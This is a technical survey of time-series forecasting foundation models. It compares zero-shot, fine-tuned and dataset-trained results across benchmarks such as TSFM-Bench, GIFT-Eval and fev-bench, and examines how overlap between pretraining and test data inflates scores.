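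### Zero-shot models against fully trained ones

In discussing their zero-shot results, Li and colleagues write that pretrained models beat dataset-trained models on most datasets, even when the latter train on all the data. The figure in their closing summary is only 10 of 21 datasets. A recount from their results gives the same figure, with the best of seven zero-shot models beating the best of seven full-shot dataset-trained models on 10 datasets and losing on 11. The recount uses mean squared error averaged over four horizons.

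| Dataset | Best zero-shot | Best dataset-trained, full-shot |
|---|---|---|
| PEMS08 (road traffic) | 0.241, Moirai | 0.292, TimeMixer |
| Traffic | 0.370, TimesFM | 0.397, PatchTST and iTransformer |
| ILI (influenza) | 1.811, TimesFM | 1.819, TimeMixer |
| Weather | 0.231, TimesFM | 0.224, PatchTST |
| Exchange | 0.390, TTM | 0.292, DLinear |
| Solar | 0.422, Chronos | 0.193, TimeMixer |

The size of the margins matters as much as the number of wins. On Traffic, the zero-shot error is 7% lower, although TimesFM's pretraining data included Traffic. On Solar, the zero-shot error is more than twice as high. The margin on influenza is less than half a percent, so repeating the experiment could easily reverse the result.

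The "best" models in each row were picked by their test error, which a user cannot know in advance. This helps the zero-shot models more because their results vary more. On PEMS08, for example, zero-shot errors range from 0.241 for Moirai to 1.730 for TTM. Karaouli and colleagues found that zero-shot accuracy depends heavily on the domains in the pretraining data, which may explain such gaps. The 10 zero-shot wins come from four models. A user who chose TimesFM in advance would see it beat PatchTST on only 5 of the 21 datasets. Chronos also beats PatchTST on 5.

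Li and colleagues ran the 5% tests on 14 of the datasets, and on those 14 we can vary the data on each side separately. The counts again compare the best model of each kind on the test data.

| Task data for pretrained models | Task data for dataset-trained models | Datasets where a pretrained model leads |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 13 of 14 |
| All | All | 9 of 14 |
| None | 5% | 7 of 14 |
| None | All | 5 of 14 |

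Pretraining helps most when pretrained models and networks trained from scratch get the same small share of the training windows. Without any task data, the pretrained models only tie with networks trained on 5% of the windows. On Solar, DLinear has an error of 0.226 after training on 5%, while the best zero-shot error is 0.422. The sampled windows span the whole training period, so a network trained on one short stretch of data might do much worse.

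The models in TSFM-Bench date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones compare better with full-shot training. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasting models on 54 energy datasets. With covariates, the median normalised root mean squared error was 0.472 for zero-shot Chronos-2 and 0.474 for TiRex-2. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had 0.611 after tuning and training on each dataset's full history, and random forest had 0.696. The weather covariates were forecasts issued at least nine hours before the forecast date, so the inputs did not include the actual future weather. The comparison has no PatchTST and no linear regression with a long context, so it shows an advantage only over tree-based models.

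### The break-even study

Instead of comparing models at one or two amounts of data, Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, looked for the amount at which a classical method catches up. They define the break-even point as

$$n^*=\min\{n:\ \mathrm{Error}(f_{\mathrm{CL}},n)\le \mathrm{Error}(f_{\mathrm{FM}})\},$$

where $f_{\mathrm{CL}}$ is a classical method trained on $n$ values and $f_{\mathrm{FM}}$ is the best zero-shot model. If zero-shot MASE is 0.80 and ARIMA scores 1.10 with 100 values, 0.85 with 500 and 0.78 with 1,000, the break-even point is 1,000.

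The study covers 30 datasets, with the first 60% of each for training and the last 20% for testing. Models do not train on the middle 20%, but they can use it as context. Jerome and Simon trained four classical methods, namely the seasonal naive forecast, exponential smoothing (ETS), ARIMA and XGBoost, on the most recent 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training part. They compared these methods with six pretrained models from the Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama families. The comparison uses the lowest error in each group, measured by MASE over up to five test windows.

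| Pattern | Datasets | Training values at break-even | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot leads at every fraction | 16 | None | Electricity, Traffic, all four ETT datasets |
| Classical method catches up with 2% or 5% | 6 | 21 to 6,324 | Exchange, Weather, Wind-Farms |
| Classical method catches up with 20% to 100% | 8 | 24 to 22,177 | Hospital, M3-Monthly, Sunspot |

Some of the differences are large. On hourly pedestrian counts, the best zero-shot model has a MASE of 0.381, while the best classical model has 1.291 even with all the training data. On M3-Monthly, ARIMA reaches 0.602, against 2.061 for the best zero-shot model. Other differences are fragile, such as the 0.4% zero-shot lead on US births.

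The lead can change back after the break-even point. On M4-Daily and Sunspot, a classical method wins with 50% of the training data, but the zero-shot model leads again at 100%. With all the training data, the zero-shot model leads on 18 of the 30 datasets. In 10 of the 14 cases, the true break-even point may be lower than the one measured, because a classical method already won at the smallest fraction on which it could run.

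Three features of the design limit what the 16, 6 and 8 can show.

The most important caveat is that, to save time, Jerome and Simon fitted ETS and ARIMA on at most the latest 200 training values. On 13 of the 30 datasets, even the 2% training set is larger than that, so these two methods used the same 200 values at all six fractions. The seasonal naive forecast has no parameters to train, so XGBoost was the only classical method that could learn from the additional data, and its settings were not tuned. Eight of the 16 datasets where zero-shot always leads are among these 13. For these eight, the result shows that an untuned XGBoost never caught up.

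The cap also affects the break-even figures. On Wind-Farms, which has a value every minute, the reported break-even point is 6,324 values, but the winning ARIMA model estimated its parameters from only the last 200 of them. The cap also rules out a model like the 512-value autoregression that did well in Xu and colleagues' tests. ETS and ARIMA could use a season of at most 24 steps, which is a full day of hourly data but only six hours of 15-minute data, so they could not fit the daily cycle on ETTm1 or ETTm2.

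Another limitation is that Jerome and Simon turned each dataset with many series into a single series, usually by standardising and averaging up to 50 of them. The Hospital data in GIFT-Eval contain 64,428 monthly values from 767 series, while the version in this study has 84 values, 50 of them for training. If the noise in 50 series is independent, averaging makes it about seven times smaller, so the average is usually smoother than the individual series. Averaging also rules out training one model on all 767 series, which is how retailers and hospitals often use XGBoost or neural networks. The results for these datasets therefore apply to smooth averages, and a shop that forecasts each product separately could find that a different model performs best.

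Jerome and Simon also give zero-shot models their full available context at every training fraction, so Chronos-Bolt can read up to 2,048 past values even when the classical methods train on 2% of the data. They disclose this choice and argue that it matches deployments where the history is available at forecasting time. But a user who has the whole history would normally train the classical method on all of it too, so the comparison at 100% is the relevant one for that user. A user with a new meter or shop has little history for either model, and the study does not test this case because it never shortens the zero-shot context.

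Jerome and Simon recommend a zero-shot model when there are fewer than 700 training values and at least slight seasonality. Ten datasets meet these conditions. With less than 20% of the history, six are too short to fit any classical method under the study's rules, so zero-shot wins by default. With the full history, classical methods lead on four of the 10. The test sets are also short. M3-Quarterly, for example, has 44 values in total, so its result depends on a single eight-quarter test window.

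Outside this group, the length of the history does little to predict which model wins. The six datasets with an early break-even have between 436 and 316,224 training values. A random forest that predicted the break-even pattern from length, seasonality and two other features was right for 40% of datasets, while always guessing "zero-shot leads" would have been right for 53%. Jerome and Simon therefore advise users to run a small trial on their own data. Given the cap on ETS and ARIMA, the trial should let the classical methods train on the entire history.

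### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

A pretrained model can also learn from the task data. In full fine-tuning, training continues from the released parameters and can change all of them. This lets the model adapt the most, but a model with 100 million parameters can overfit a short series, meaning that it memorises the noise and then forecasts new values badly.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, changes far fewer numbers. A neural network consists largely of weight matrices, which multiply the inputs to each layer. LoRA freezes an original matrix $W$ and adds the product of two small matrices:

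$$W' = W + BA .$$

$W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. With $d=k=768$ and $r=8$, together they contain 12,288 numbers, about 2% of the 589,824 in $W$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially makes the same forecasts as the zero-shot version. After training, developers can add $BA$ to $W$ permanently, so forecasting takes no longer than before.

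A LoRA model can be either few-shot or full-shot, so a results table should state both the fine-tuning method and the amount of data.

### Where fine-tuning hurts

More task data can make a pretrained model worse. In TSFM-Bench, fine-tuning Timer on 5% of the windows improved it on 11 of 14 datasets. On Solar, its error fell from 0.651 to 0.194, almost equal to that of the best full-shot network. But on 11 of the 14 datasets, fine-tuning Timer on all the windows gave a higher error than using only 5%. On ETTm1, its error was 0.356 with 5% of the windows and 0.431 with all of them.

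The full-shot result may be worse because of longer training rather than the extra data. Li and colleagues allowed up to 20 passes through the training data in both cases, and a pass through all the windows has about 20 times as many parameter updates as a pass through 5% of them. The full-shot model could therefore move much further from its pretrained parameters. Training both models for the same number of updates would separate the effect of more data from the effect of longer training.

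TimesFM became worse on 7 of the 14 datasets after fine-tuning on 5% of the training data. On Wind, its error rose from 1.613 to 21.201. For some of these datasets, the average error hides a difference between short and long forecasts. On Solar, fine-tuning reduced the error from 0.352 to 0.229 at 96 steps (16 hours) but raised it from 0.463 to 1.484 at 336 steps (56 hours).

Some of the fine-tuning results in TSFM-Bench need checking before anyone relies on them. Moirai's average error after 5% fine-tuning equals its zero-shot error to three decimals on 12 of 14 datasets, and Chronos's does on seven. Real changes to the parameters would rarely leave so many scores unchanged, so the stopping rule may have kept the original parameters, or the zero-shot scores may have been carried over. Moirai's reported error on Covid-19 falls from 5.673 zero-shot to 0.241 full-shot, but this is almost certainly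 a copying mistake, because the full-shot scores at all four horizons are identical to those on PEMS08, a road traffic dataset.

Jerome and Simon also found little benefit from LoRA. With all the training data, the best LoRA model beat the best zero-shot model on 16 of 30 datasets, but the median improvement was 0.6%. LoRA was more than 5% better on three datasets and more than 5% worse on 11. Error increased most on short series, by 52% on M4-Weekly, where MASE rose from 0.509 to 0.772, and by 51% on M4-Monthly. Full fine-tuning beat zero-shot on nine datasets, but sometimes failed completely with small training sets. For example, the largest Moirai model reached a MASE above 20 on Hospital, compared with 1.22 for the best zero-shot model.

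The study's training recipe probably contributed to both the small gains and the large losses. Each model was trained for 50 to 300 updates, with one randomly chosen window per update. On ETTm1, 300 windows are less than 1% of those available, so even the "full data" model was trained on very little of the dataset. The recipe also had no validation step to stop training or reject a harmful result. The study is good evidence against fine-tuning a model on a short series without checking the outcome, but it doesn't tell us much about what careful fine-tuning could achieve on a long one.

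In *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026) used a much larger training budget, fine-tuning Chronos-2 and TTM-R3 (a recent version of TTM) with 4,000 updates on each of 95 GIFT-Eval configurations. The table shows average quantile loss as a fraction of the seasonal naive forecast's loss, so lower is better.

| Dataset size | Chronos-2, zero-shot | Chronos-2, full fine-tuning | Chronos-2, LoRA on all data | Chronos-2, LoRA on 20% | TTM-R3, zero-shot | TTM-R3, full fine-tuning |
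|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.423 | 0.577 | 0.477 | 0.471 | 0.494 | 0.492 |
| Medium | 0.364 | 0.387 | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.391 | 0.391 |
| Large | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.301 | 0.330 | 0.355 | 0.350 |

On small datasets, full fine-tuning increased Chronos-2's loss by 36% and LoRA increased it by 13%. LoRA on all the data reduced the loss by 2% on medium datasets and 3% on large ones. TTM-R3's loss changed very little. TTM-R3 has at most 36 million parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2.

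The fixed budget of 4,000 updates may explain much of the damage on small datasets. The weekly version of one ETT dataset has 103 time steps and seven variables, which gives at most 721 windows. At 32 windows per update, training would go through them about 178 times. Laglil and colleagues acknowledge that the same learning rate and number of updates may not suit every dataset. Both models had also seen part of the GIFT-Eval training data during pretraining, so they may have gained less from fine-tuning than they would have on unfamiliar data.

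The abstract of *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* calls the improvement from fine-tuning consistent, which overstates these results. Laglil and colleagues also divide the results into 15 combinations of domain and horizon, and count only five where zero-shot Chronos-2 beats every fine-tuned version. But this count compares zero-shot with the best of three fine-tuned versions, again chosen by test score. A user who chose LoRA on all the data in advance would have beaten zero-shot in eight of the 15 combinations, tied in one and lost in six. Full fine-tuning won in three, all in transport.

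The result also depends on the error measure. On energy data at medium horizons, LoRA with 20% of the data reduced Chronos-2's percentage error by 14% but increased its quantile loss by 18%, meaning that its single-value forecasts improved while its forecast ranges became less reliable. This would help someone who needs only one number, but not a grid operator who plans reserves from the upper quantiles.

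Results on specialised data are also mixed. In Obermeier and colleagues' energy benchmark, zero-shot models with covariates performed best overall, ahead of the fine-tuned models. In *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025), fine-tuning greatly improved the first version of TimesFM, whose zero-shot forecasts of financial returns were extremely poor. It made the second version worse at all four context lengths tested. Neither version matched the best benchmark models after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning seems to help more when the zero-shot forecasts are poor, but the fine-tuned model can still perform worse than a simpler one.

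### Where fine-tuning helps

The clearest positive results come from methods designed for time series. *Multi-Scale Finetuning for Encoder-based Time Series Foundation Models* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary fine-tuning ties a model too closely to the sampling rate of its training data. Hourly electricity use, for example, shows short-term habits, while daily averages show broader trends. The proposed method makes coarser copies of each series by repeatedly averaging neighbouring values, trains separate LoRA matrices for each copy, and learns how to combine the forecasts. Applied to Moirai, Moment and UniTS, it beat full fine-tuning, ordinary LoRA and leading networks trained from scratch. Qiao, Liu and colleagues ran these tests themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful.

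How developers divide the fine-tuning data can also affect the result. *Adapting Time Series Foundation Models through Data Mixtures* (2026) considers a user who has several related datasets and wants better forecasts on new ones from the same field. The user could train one LoRA module on all the data or a separate module on each dataset. But a single dataset can contain several kinds of behaviour, for example because its variables differ or because conditions changed over time. The proposed method, MixFT, regroups the data into more uniform sets and trains a module on each. It forecast better than either alternative. These forecasts are still zero-shot in the sense used here because the model isn't trained on the new datasets, although it has learned from closely related data.

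Fine-tuning can also address a known weakness. *Chronos-2* (2026) reports that its model is most effective at using one series to predict another when the delay between them is up to about 30 time steps. For longer delays, the paper suggests fine-tuning or a coarser sampling rate. This is a more specific reason to fine-tune than improving general accuracy, and a user can test whether the model now handles longer delays better.

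### What a fair fine-tuning protocol fixes

The studies above use the same word for very different amounts of training.

| Source | Training budget | Learning rate | When training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Up to 20 passes through the data | 0.0001 | After three checks without improvement on validation data |
| Jerome and Simon | 50 to 300 updates, 1 window each | 0.0005 for LoRA, 0.0001 for full | After a fixed number of updates |
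| Laglil and colleagues, Chronos-2 | 4,000 updates, 32 windows each | 0.00001 for LoRA, 0.0001 for full | After a fixed number of updates |
| *Foundations without Fundamentals* | Up to 250,000 updates, 256 windows each | 0.0001 | When validation loss keeps rising |

The training budgets range from 50 windows to a maximum of 64 million, counting repeats, and the LoRA learning rates differ by a factor of 50. A finding that fine-tuning helped or hurt means little without these details.

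A fair protocol first fixes which dates and series the model trains on, how windows are chosen, and how much of the record is set aside for validation. If the aim is to test how models perform with little data, the validation values should count towards the data limit. Competing models trained on the dataset should get the same training and validation data.

It also states the training budget as the number of updates and the number of windows per update, because the same number of passes means far more training on a large dataset than on a small one. Each model should get the same number of trials to tune its settings, including the learning rate and the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning, and the final settings should be chosen based on validation data.

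The stopping rule needs validation data that cover several forecast windows, since a single unusual week could otherwise determine when training ends. The candidates should include the zero-shot model, so that the protocol keeps it if fine-tuning does not improve the validation forecasts.

This check would have been possible for the largest LoRA loss that Jerome and Simon report, which was 52% on M4-Weekly. M4-Weekly has 379 values, and the middle 20%, which they used only as context, covers about 76 weeks. That is enough for five separate 13-week validation forecasts, which might well have revealed the loss before the test. A benchmark that applies the rule should still publish the zero-shot and fine-tuned scores separately, along with how often each did better in validation, because the selected score alone doesn't show how often fine-tuning failed.

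## Overlap between pretraining data and test data

Pretraining collections and benchmarks draw on the same public archives, so a model may have already trained on the series it has to forecast. If it has, its zero-shot score will overstate how well it would forecast a new customer's data. A fine-tuning protocol can't prevent this because it controls only the data a user gives the model, not the data the developers used before release.

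### Why a split by date is not enough

For a dataset-trained model, splitting the data by date is enough to prevent overlap. If a network trains on a city's electricity demand up to the end of 2018 and then forecasts 2019, all its training data comes from before the test period. It therefore uses only information that would have been available to a grid operator at the time.

A pretrained model released in 2024 may have been trained on data that carries information about a benchmark's test period. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, describe two ways this can happen. Direct leakage means that the pretraining data included data from the benchmark dataset. Indirect leakage means that it included other series that cover the test period and are correlated with the test series. For example, a model tested on a city's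 demand in 2019 may not have been trained on that series, but it may have been trained on the city's temperatures in 2019 or on demand in a neighbouring city. A heatwave in July 2019 would affect all three series.

Direct leakage can involve either the test part of the split or the earlier part. If a model has trained on the test part, its training data included the values it has to forecast. Shchur and colleagues and the GIFT-Eval leaderboard also rule out training on the earlier part alone.

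When a training series covers the same dates as a different test series, the overlap matters only if something drives both series during the test period. For example, the test period for Melbourne pedestrian counts in the Monash archive falls at the end of April 2020. Moirai, Toto and two other models use both these counts and Melbourne weather records that run to May 2021, which Meyer and colleagues list as a possible case of indirect leakage. But Melbourne was in lockdown that April, which weather records would not show, so the weather data may have helped very little.

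### Tracing the data

Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 pretrained models that appeared at leading machine learning venues up to January 2026. They identified 401 datasets and recorded whether each model's developers used them for pretraining, for training and testing with a split by date, or only for zero-shot tests. Only 6% of the datasets, or about 24, had never been in any model's pretraining or fine-tuning data.

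That figure applies to a comparison of all 22 models. Two or three models will usually have more clean datasets in common, so a small comparison is easier to run fairly than a large leaderboard. The number of clean datasets can only fall as developers release more models.

The same dataset can be pretraining data for one model and zero-shot test data for another. Lag-Llama and Timer were pretrained on Australian Electricity Demand, Moirai was trained on one part of it and tested on another, and Chronos and TimesFM were tested on it zero-shot. Similarly, Lag-Llama's pretraining data included some of the ETT data from the long-horizon set.

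Dataset names don't reliably show what the datasets contain. One set of Portuguese electricity records appears as "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014", "Electricity" and "ECL". Monash's "Elecdemand" is part of Australian Electricity Demand with every value divided by 1,000. Conversely, two collections contain car ride data from 2015 and cite the same source, but one holds Uber trips and the other Lyft trips. *It's TIME* (2026), which introduces a benchmark built from fresh datasets, adds that people can't spot a copied series by reading it, the way they might spot a copied paragraph.

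The Solar data, for example, can be hard to trace because several collections took different pieces of the original simulated or measured output from solar plants across the United States.

| Collection | Area | Sampling | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos pretraining data | All states | 5 minutes, hourly | Pretraining |
| Monash archive | Alabama | 10 minutes, weekly | Pretraining for TTM and Lag-Llama |
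| GIFT-Eval | Alabama | 10 minutes, hourly, daily, weekly | Testing |
| fev-bench | Taken from GIFT-Eval | Daily, weekly | Testing |

Chronos's developers took the data from the original provider, while GIFT-Eval's developers took it from a repository that had kept only the Alabama data, so comparing download links would not reveal the overlap. The developers of TiRex and Toto noticed the connection and left the dataset out as a precaution. TiRex's developers said they could not easily confirm whether the copies were identical. Sundial's developers say they removed overlaps with GIFT-Eval but do not list what they removed.

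Even with this overlap, Chronos's error on Solar in TSFM-Bench was more than twice that of the best network trained on the dataset. TSFM-Bench's Solar set has ten-minute steps and appears to be the same Alabama data. Overlap therefore means that a score may be inflated, but doesn't prove it.

Hourly Traffic data appears to have been in TimesFM's pretraining data, and the paper that introduced TimesFM also reports a score on it as part of the Monash evaluation. Meyer and colleagues found this only while compiling their audit, after the TimesFM paper had passed peer review. They note that finding out what a model was trained on can require reading the appendix and sometimes the source code.

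### How much leakage changes a score

The simplest approach is to compare a model's lead on leaked datasets with its lead on clean ones. In an early version of TSFM-Bench, three test datasets had been in the pretraining data of TimesFM, UniTS or TTM. Meyer and colleagues report that on these datasets the leaking models had errors "47% - 184% lower" than the best non-leaking models, compared with a lead of 0.3% to 14% on the other datasets. An error cannot be 184% lower, so the figures presumably show how much higher the other models' errors were. The comparison also can't rule out that the leaking models had a larger lead because they suit those three datasets.

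**Retraining Moirai.** Salesforce AI Research had a better test available because it could retrain its own model. The original Moirai's pretraining data contained a small part of GIFT-Eval, which Meyer and colleagues put at 0.1% of the evaluation data. Salesforce trained the same architecture again on its non-overlapping collection. These are some of the resulting percentage errors, with the original model first in each pair:

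| Data | Model size | Short horizon | Medium horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle traffic, 5 minutes | Small | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.70 / 0.75 |
| Seattle traffic, 5 minutes | Large | 0.66 / 0.83 | 0.33 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.81 |
| Shenzhen taxis, 15 minutes | Small | 0.95 / 1.11 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 2.12 / 2.30 |
| Shenzhen taxis, 15 minutes | Large | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.60 | 2.14 / 2.24 |

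The large model gained most on Seattle traffic, where the original's error at the medium horizon was 61% lower. But on the taxi data, the original was worse at that horizon.

Meyer and colleagues find that the original's error was lower on average by 0.04 for the small model, 0.13 for the base model and 0.34 for the large one. A gap that grows with model size is plausible, since larger models can memorise more, but the 0.34 is unreliable. In their table, the short and medium results for the M-DENSE traffic dataset are identical to the medium and long results for hourly Seattle data, so some numbers are probably in the wrong cells. One extreme pair, 0.47 against 1.18, therefore enters the large model's average twice. That pair and another, 0.49 against 1.69, account for nearly two thirds of the 0.34.

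The two versions of Moirai were trained on different collections, so differences between those collections other than the overlap may also have affected the results.

Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024), whose work Meyer and colleagues describe, tested indirect leakage using 2024 ridership figures for Madrid's metro, buses, roads and trains. They excluded the metro data from training and tested two models on it. One model trained on the other series only up to the start of the metro test period, while the other also trained on their values during that period. The mean absolute error on the metro was 439.14 for the first model and 248.24 for the second, about 43% lower.

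This test shows the effect indirect leakage can have in favourable conditions, because nearly every training series was closely related to the metro. A large pretraining collection would contain far more unrelated data.

**The COVID stock market crash.** Meyer and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on 484 series, seven of which were stock indices such as Germany's DAX and Japan's Nikkei 225. The indices stopped in December 2019 in one version and ran to December 2020 in the other. To limit the potential leak, they kept the values that could carry it to about 1,600 of roughly 206,000 training values. Both versions then forecast the American S&P 500, which was in neither training set, through 2020.

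Up to 1 May, the average error over ten seeds was about 217 for the clean model and 190 for the leaking one. The leaking model had the lower error with eight of the ten seeds. Pairing the runs by seed gives a 95% interval of about 4 to 50 for the difference of 27, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain. After 1 May the averages were almost the same, at 108.3 and 108.7.

Part of the gain may have another explanation. The clean model's stock data began in 2015 and contained no comparable crash, so the leaking model may have learned how markets behave in any crash, not just this one. A third model, trained on indices that included the 2008 crash but stopped in 2019, would help separate the two explanations. Learning from 2008 would be fair, because a forecaster in early 2020 had that data.

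### The rain-gauge study

The experiments so far either used small models or swapped entire training collections. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, November 2026) measured the effect of overlap in released models without retraining them.

The pretraining data of Chronos includes records from one group of American rain gauges but not from others in the same national network. Yang and colleagues took 299 stretches of 576 days from the included gauges and 300 from the others, all between 2010 and 2014. They confirmed value by value that the first group was in the released training files. For the second group, they could only check that no dataset in the published list contained the gauges' own records.

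Chronos converts values into discrete tokens, much as a language model does with words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The error measure in this study is cross-entropy over the forecast:

$$\mathrm{CE}=-\sum_t \log p(\text{actual token}_t \mid \text{earlier tokens}).$$

This measure is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what happened. The more familiar measures were of little use here. About 73% of days were dry, so every model's median forecast was zero on most days, and MASE barely changed between a model with 20 million parameters and one with 709 million.

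If familiarity helped, cross-entropy would be lower for the included gauges. It was slightly higher in all four versions of Chronos. Part of the reason was that those gauges had rainfall that was harder to forecast, so Yang and colleagues adjusted for difficulty with a regression:

$$\mathrm{CE}=\alpha+\beta\,\mathbf{1}[\text{gauge in the pretraining data}]+\gamma d+\varepsilon .$$

Here $d$ is the amount of rain in the forecast period relative to the usual day-to-day change, and $\beta$ is the remaining difference between the groups. For the 46-million-parameter model, $\beta$ was +3.15, with a 95% interval from −6.46 to 12.89. The end of the interval that most favours leakage, −6.46, is 4.8% of the average cross-entropy for the gauges outside the collection, and the study uses this percentage as its bound on how much membership in the pretraining data could have helped. Across the four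 models, the bound was 4.8% to 5.2%, or up to 5.7% when the calculation allowed for nearby gauges recording the same storms.

Five models from other families, apparently not trained on either group, also performed worse on the included gauges. A comparison with these models gave a similar bound of 5.8% without adjustment for difficulty.

A gap as large as the 5% bound would not be negligible, because it would mean the model gave about 10% more probability to the actual values, on a geometric average over the forecast. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 11.5%. The bound is lower than that because the measured difference happened to be in the opposite direction from what leakage would produce.

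Yang and colleagues planted rainfall records in a training set to find out how many times a model must be trained on a record before its forecasts of that record noticeably improve. They counted each presentation of the whole 576-day window as one exposure. They continued training six released models and compared the planted records with 400 they never planted. The planted records included exact copies, near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.99, and blends with another series.

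| Model | Exposures before exact copies were detectable | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 709 million parameters | 8 | Not detected | Not detected |
| TimesFM 1.0 | 9 | 40 | 20 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 | Not detected | Not detected |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | Not detected | One isolated result, at 10 |
| Moirai, small | Not detected at up to 320 | Not detected | Not detected |

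The lowest figures for the larger Chronos and for TimesFM 1.0 come from a second run that checked the models more often. By comparison, Yang and colleagues estimate that Chronos saw each day of the real rain records about 1.2 times in unmixed form during pretraining. It had about a one in 551 chance of seeing a particular 576-day window exactly. This low exposure probably explains why the gap was too small to detect.

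The thresholds do not transfer directly to pretraining. The planted copies made up 19% of the training set and came last in training. In a real pretraining run, billions of other values would follow them, so a record would probably have to appear more often before a model memorized it.

### Why the estimates differ

The 43% error reduction in Madrid and the bound of about 5% for rain gauges are compatible because the two studies measure different things. The Madrid test measured indirect leakage, while the rain gauge bound covers only the extra benefit of having seen a gauge's own record. The gauges outside Chronos's pretraining data were typically 39 km from one inside it, and their records had a median correlation of 0.63 with the closest match nearby. Any help from having seen the same storms at another gauge therefore went to both groups and cancelled out, so the bound does not limit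 indirect leakage.

The amount of exposure also differed. Almost all of the Madrid model's training data was relevant to the metro, while Chronos was trained on each rain record about once, among a great many other series.

The effect of overlap probably also depends on the type of data. Traffic on a given road follows a similar pattern each week, so training on its earlier values helps a model predict later ones. Daily rainfall has no such weekly pattern, so the same amount of overlap could help more on GIFT-Eval's traffic data than on rain gauge data.

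The two results for Moirai are also compatible. Yang and colleagues found no memorisation in the small version, which also gained least from leakage in Salesforce's experiment. The large gains came from the large version, which Yang and colleagues left out because they could not train it stably.

Even an effect within the 5% bound could change a ranking. In fev-bench, TiRex's average error is only 0.7% lower than that of TimesFM-2.5, so a small advantage on a few tasks would be enough to swap their order. We can't subtract one percentage from the other, though, because quantile loss and cross-entropy are different scales.

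### Auditing a model by how it adapts

Most benchmark designers can't inspect the full pretraining data, so it would be useful to detect overlap by testing the model itself. Low error is weak evidence of overlap, because a model can easily forecast a smooth seasonal series it has never seen. *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead uses how quickly the model adapts, on the premise that a model pretrained on a dataset should improve quickly during fine-tuning while its parameters hardly change.

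The audit fine-tunes the model for ten passes through the dataset. After each pass $t$, it records the loss $\ell_t$ and how far the parameters $\theta_t$ have moved, and calculates

$$a_t=\frac{(\ell_0-\ell_t)/\ell_0}{\lVert\theta_t-\theta_0\rVert}.$$

If the loss falls by 20% while the parameters move by 2 units, $a_t$ is 0.1. If they move by half a unit, $a_t$ is 0.4, which is more suspicious. Easy datasets also produce high values, so the audit repeats the measurement with four reference models that have had no pretraining on time series. A logistic regression then converts the differences between the models into a probability of overlap. The audit flags a dataset only if its score exceeds the score of every known clean dataset in the calibration data.

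Li, Xie and colleagues tested this on six pretrained models and 137 datasets. The best version had an average Matthews correlation of 0.125, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Its balanced accuracy was 60%, against 50% for guessing. It beat the alternatives they tried but is far too weak to determine whether a particular score is valid.

Pooling all six models raised the correlation to 0.498, but this probably doesn't mean the audit works better than the lower figure suggests. The share of datasets labelled as leaked ranged from 9% for TimesFM 2.0 to 96% for the first Moirai, so a method can score well on the pooled data partly by distinguishing between the models.

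The labels are also uncertain because they come from official documentation, and "clean" means only that the documentation doesn't mention the dataset. The labels can overstate overlap too, since they count daily Solar data among TiRex's training sources, although TiRex's developers reported leaving the dataset out.

Li, Xie and colleagues also applied the audit to 50 datasets from the *It's TIME* benchmark, which was assembled after the six models were released. The audit correctly left 97% of the 300 model-dataset pairs unflagged. This shows that it produces few false positives, but not how well it detects real overlap, since a method that never flagged anything would have scored 100%.

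Yang and colleagues tried one of the audit's signals, parameter movement, on their rain gauges. Parameters should move less for data the model has already seen, but they moved by 0.74% for gauges in Chronos's pretraining data and 0.71% for gauges outside it. For records planted 32 times and seen 320 times, the figure fell to 0.27%. The signal therefore appears after heavy exposure but did not detect the much lighter exposure of actual pretraining. This experiment did not test the full audit, which combines several signals.

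### What benchmarks do about reported overlap

Without a reliable test for overlap, benchmarks depend on what developers report. Shchur and colleagues ask the developers of pretrained models to state, for each fev-bench task, whether they trained on any part of the dataset.

| Pretrained model | Tasks with reported overlap, out of 100 | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai-2.0 | 28 | 39.3% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 10 | 42.2% |
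| Toto | 8 | 40.8% |
| FlowState | 8 | 39.9% |
| TiRex | 1 | 42.6% |
| Sundial | 1 | 33.4% |
| Chronos-2 | 0 | 47.3% |
| TabPFN-TS | 0 | 41.5% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0 | 38.9% |

Excluding every model with any overlap would remove six of the nine pretrained models in fev-bench, including TiRex and Sundial, which each overlap on a single task. It would also give developers a strong reason not to disclose overlap.

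Flagging overlap, as the GIFT-Eval leaderboard does, is less strict, but it leaves the inflated scores in the results. A reader who ignores the flags sees a ranking that mixes scores on data that was in a model's pretraining set with scores on data that wasn't.

Dropping the affected tasks removes the inflated scores. If the benchmark drops them only for the affected model, the models' averages cover different sets of tasks and are no longer comparable. If it drops them for every model, each new submission can shrink the benchmark, and Moirai-2.0 alone would remove 28 tasks.

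Shchur and colleagues chose a fourth option, which is to replace a model's results on tasks reported to overlap with its pretraining data with those of Chronos-Bolt, the best fully zero-shot model for single series when they released the benchmark. All 100 tasks stay in the benchmark, and a strong model loses its advantage on the overlapping ones.

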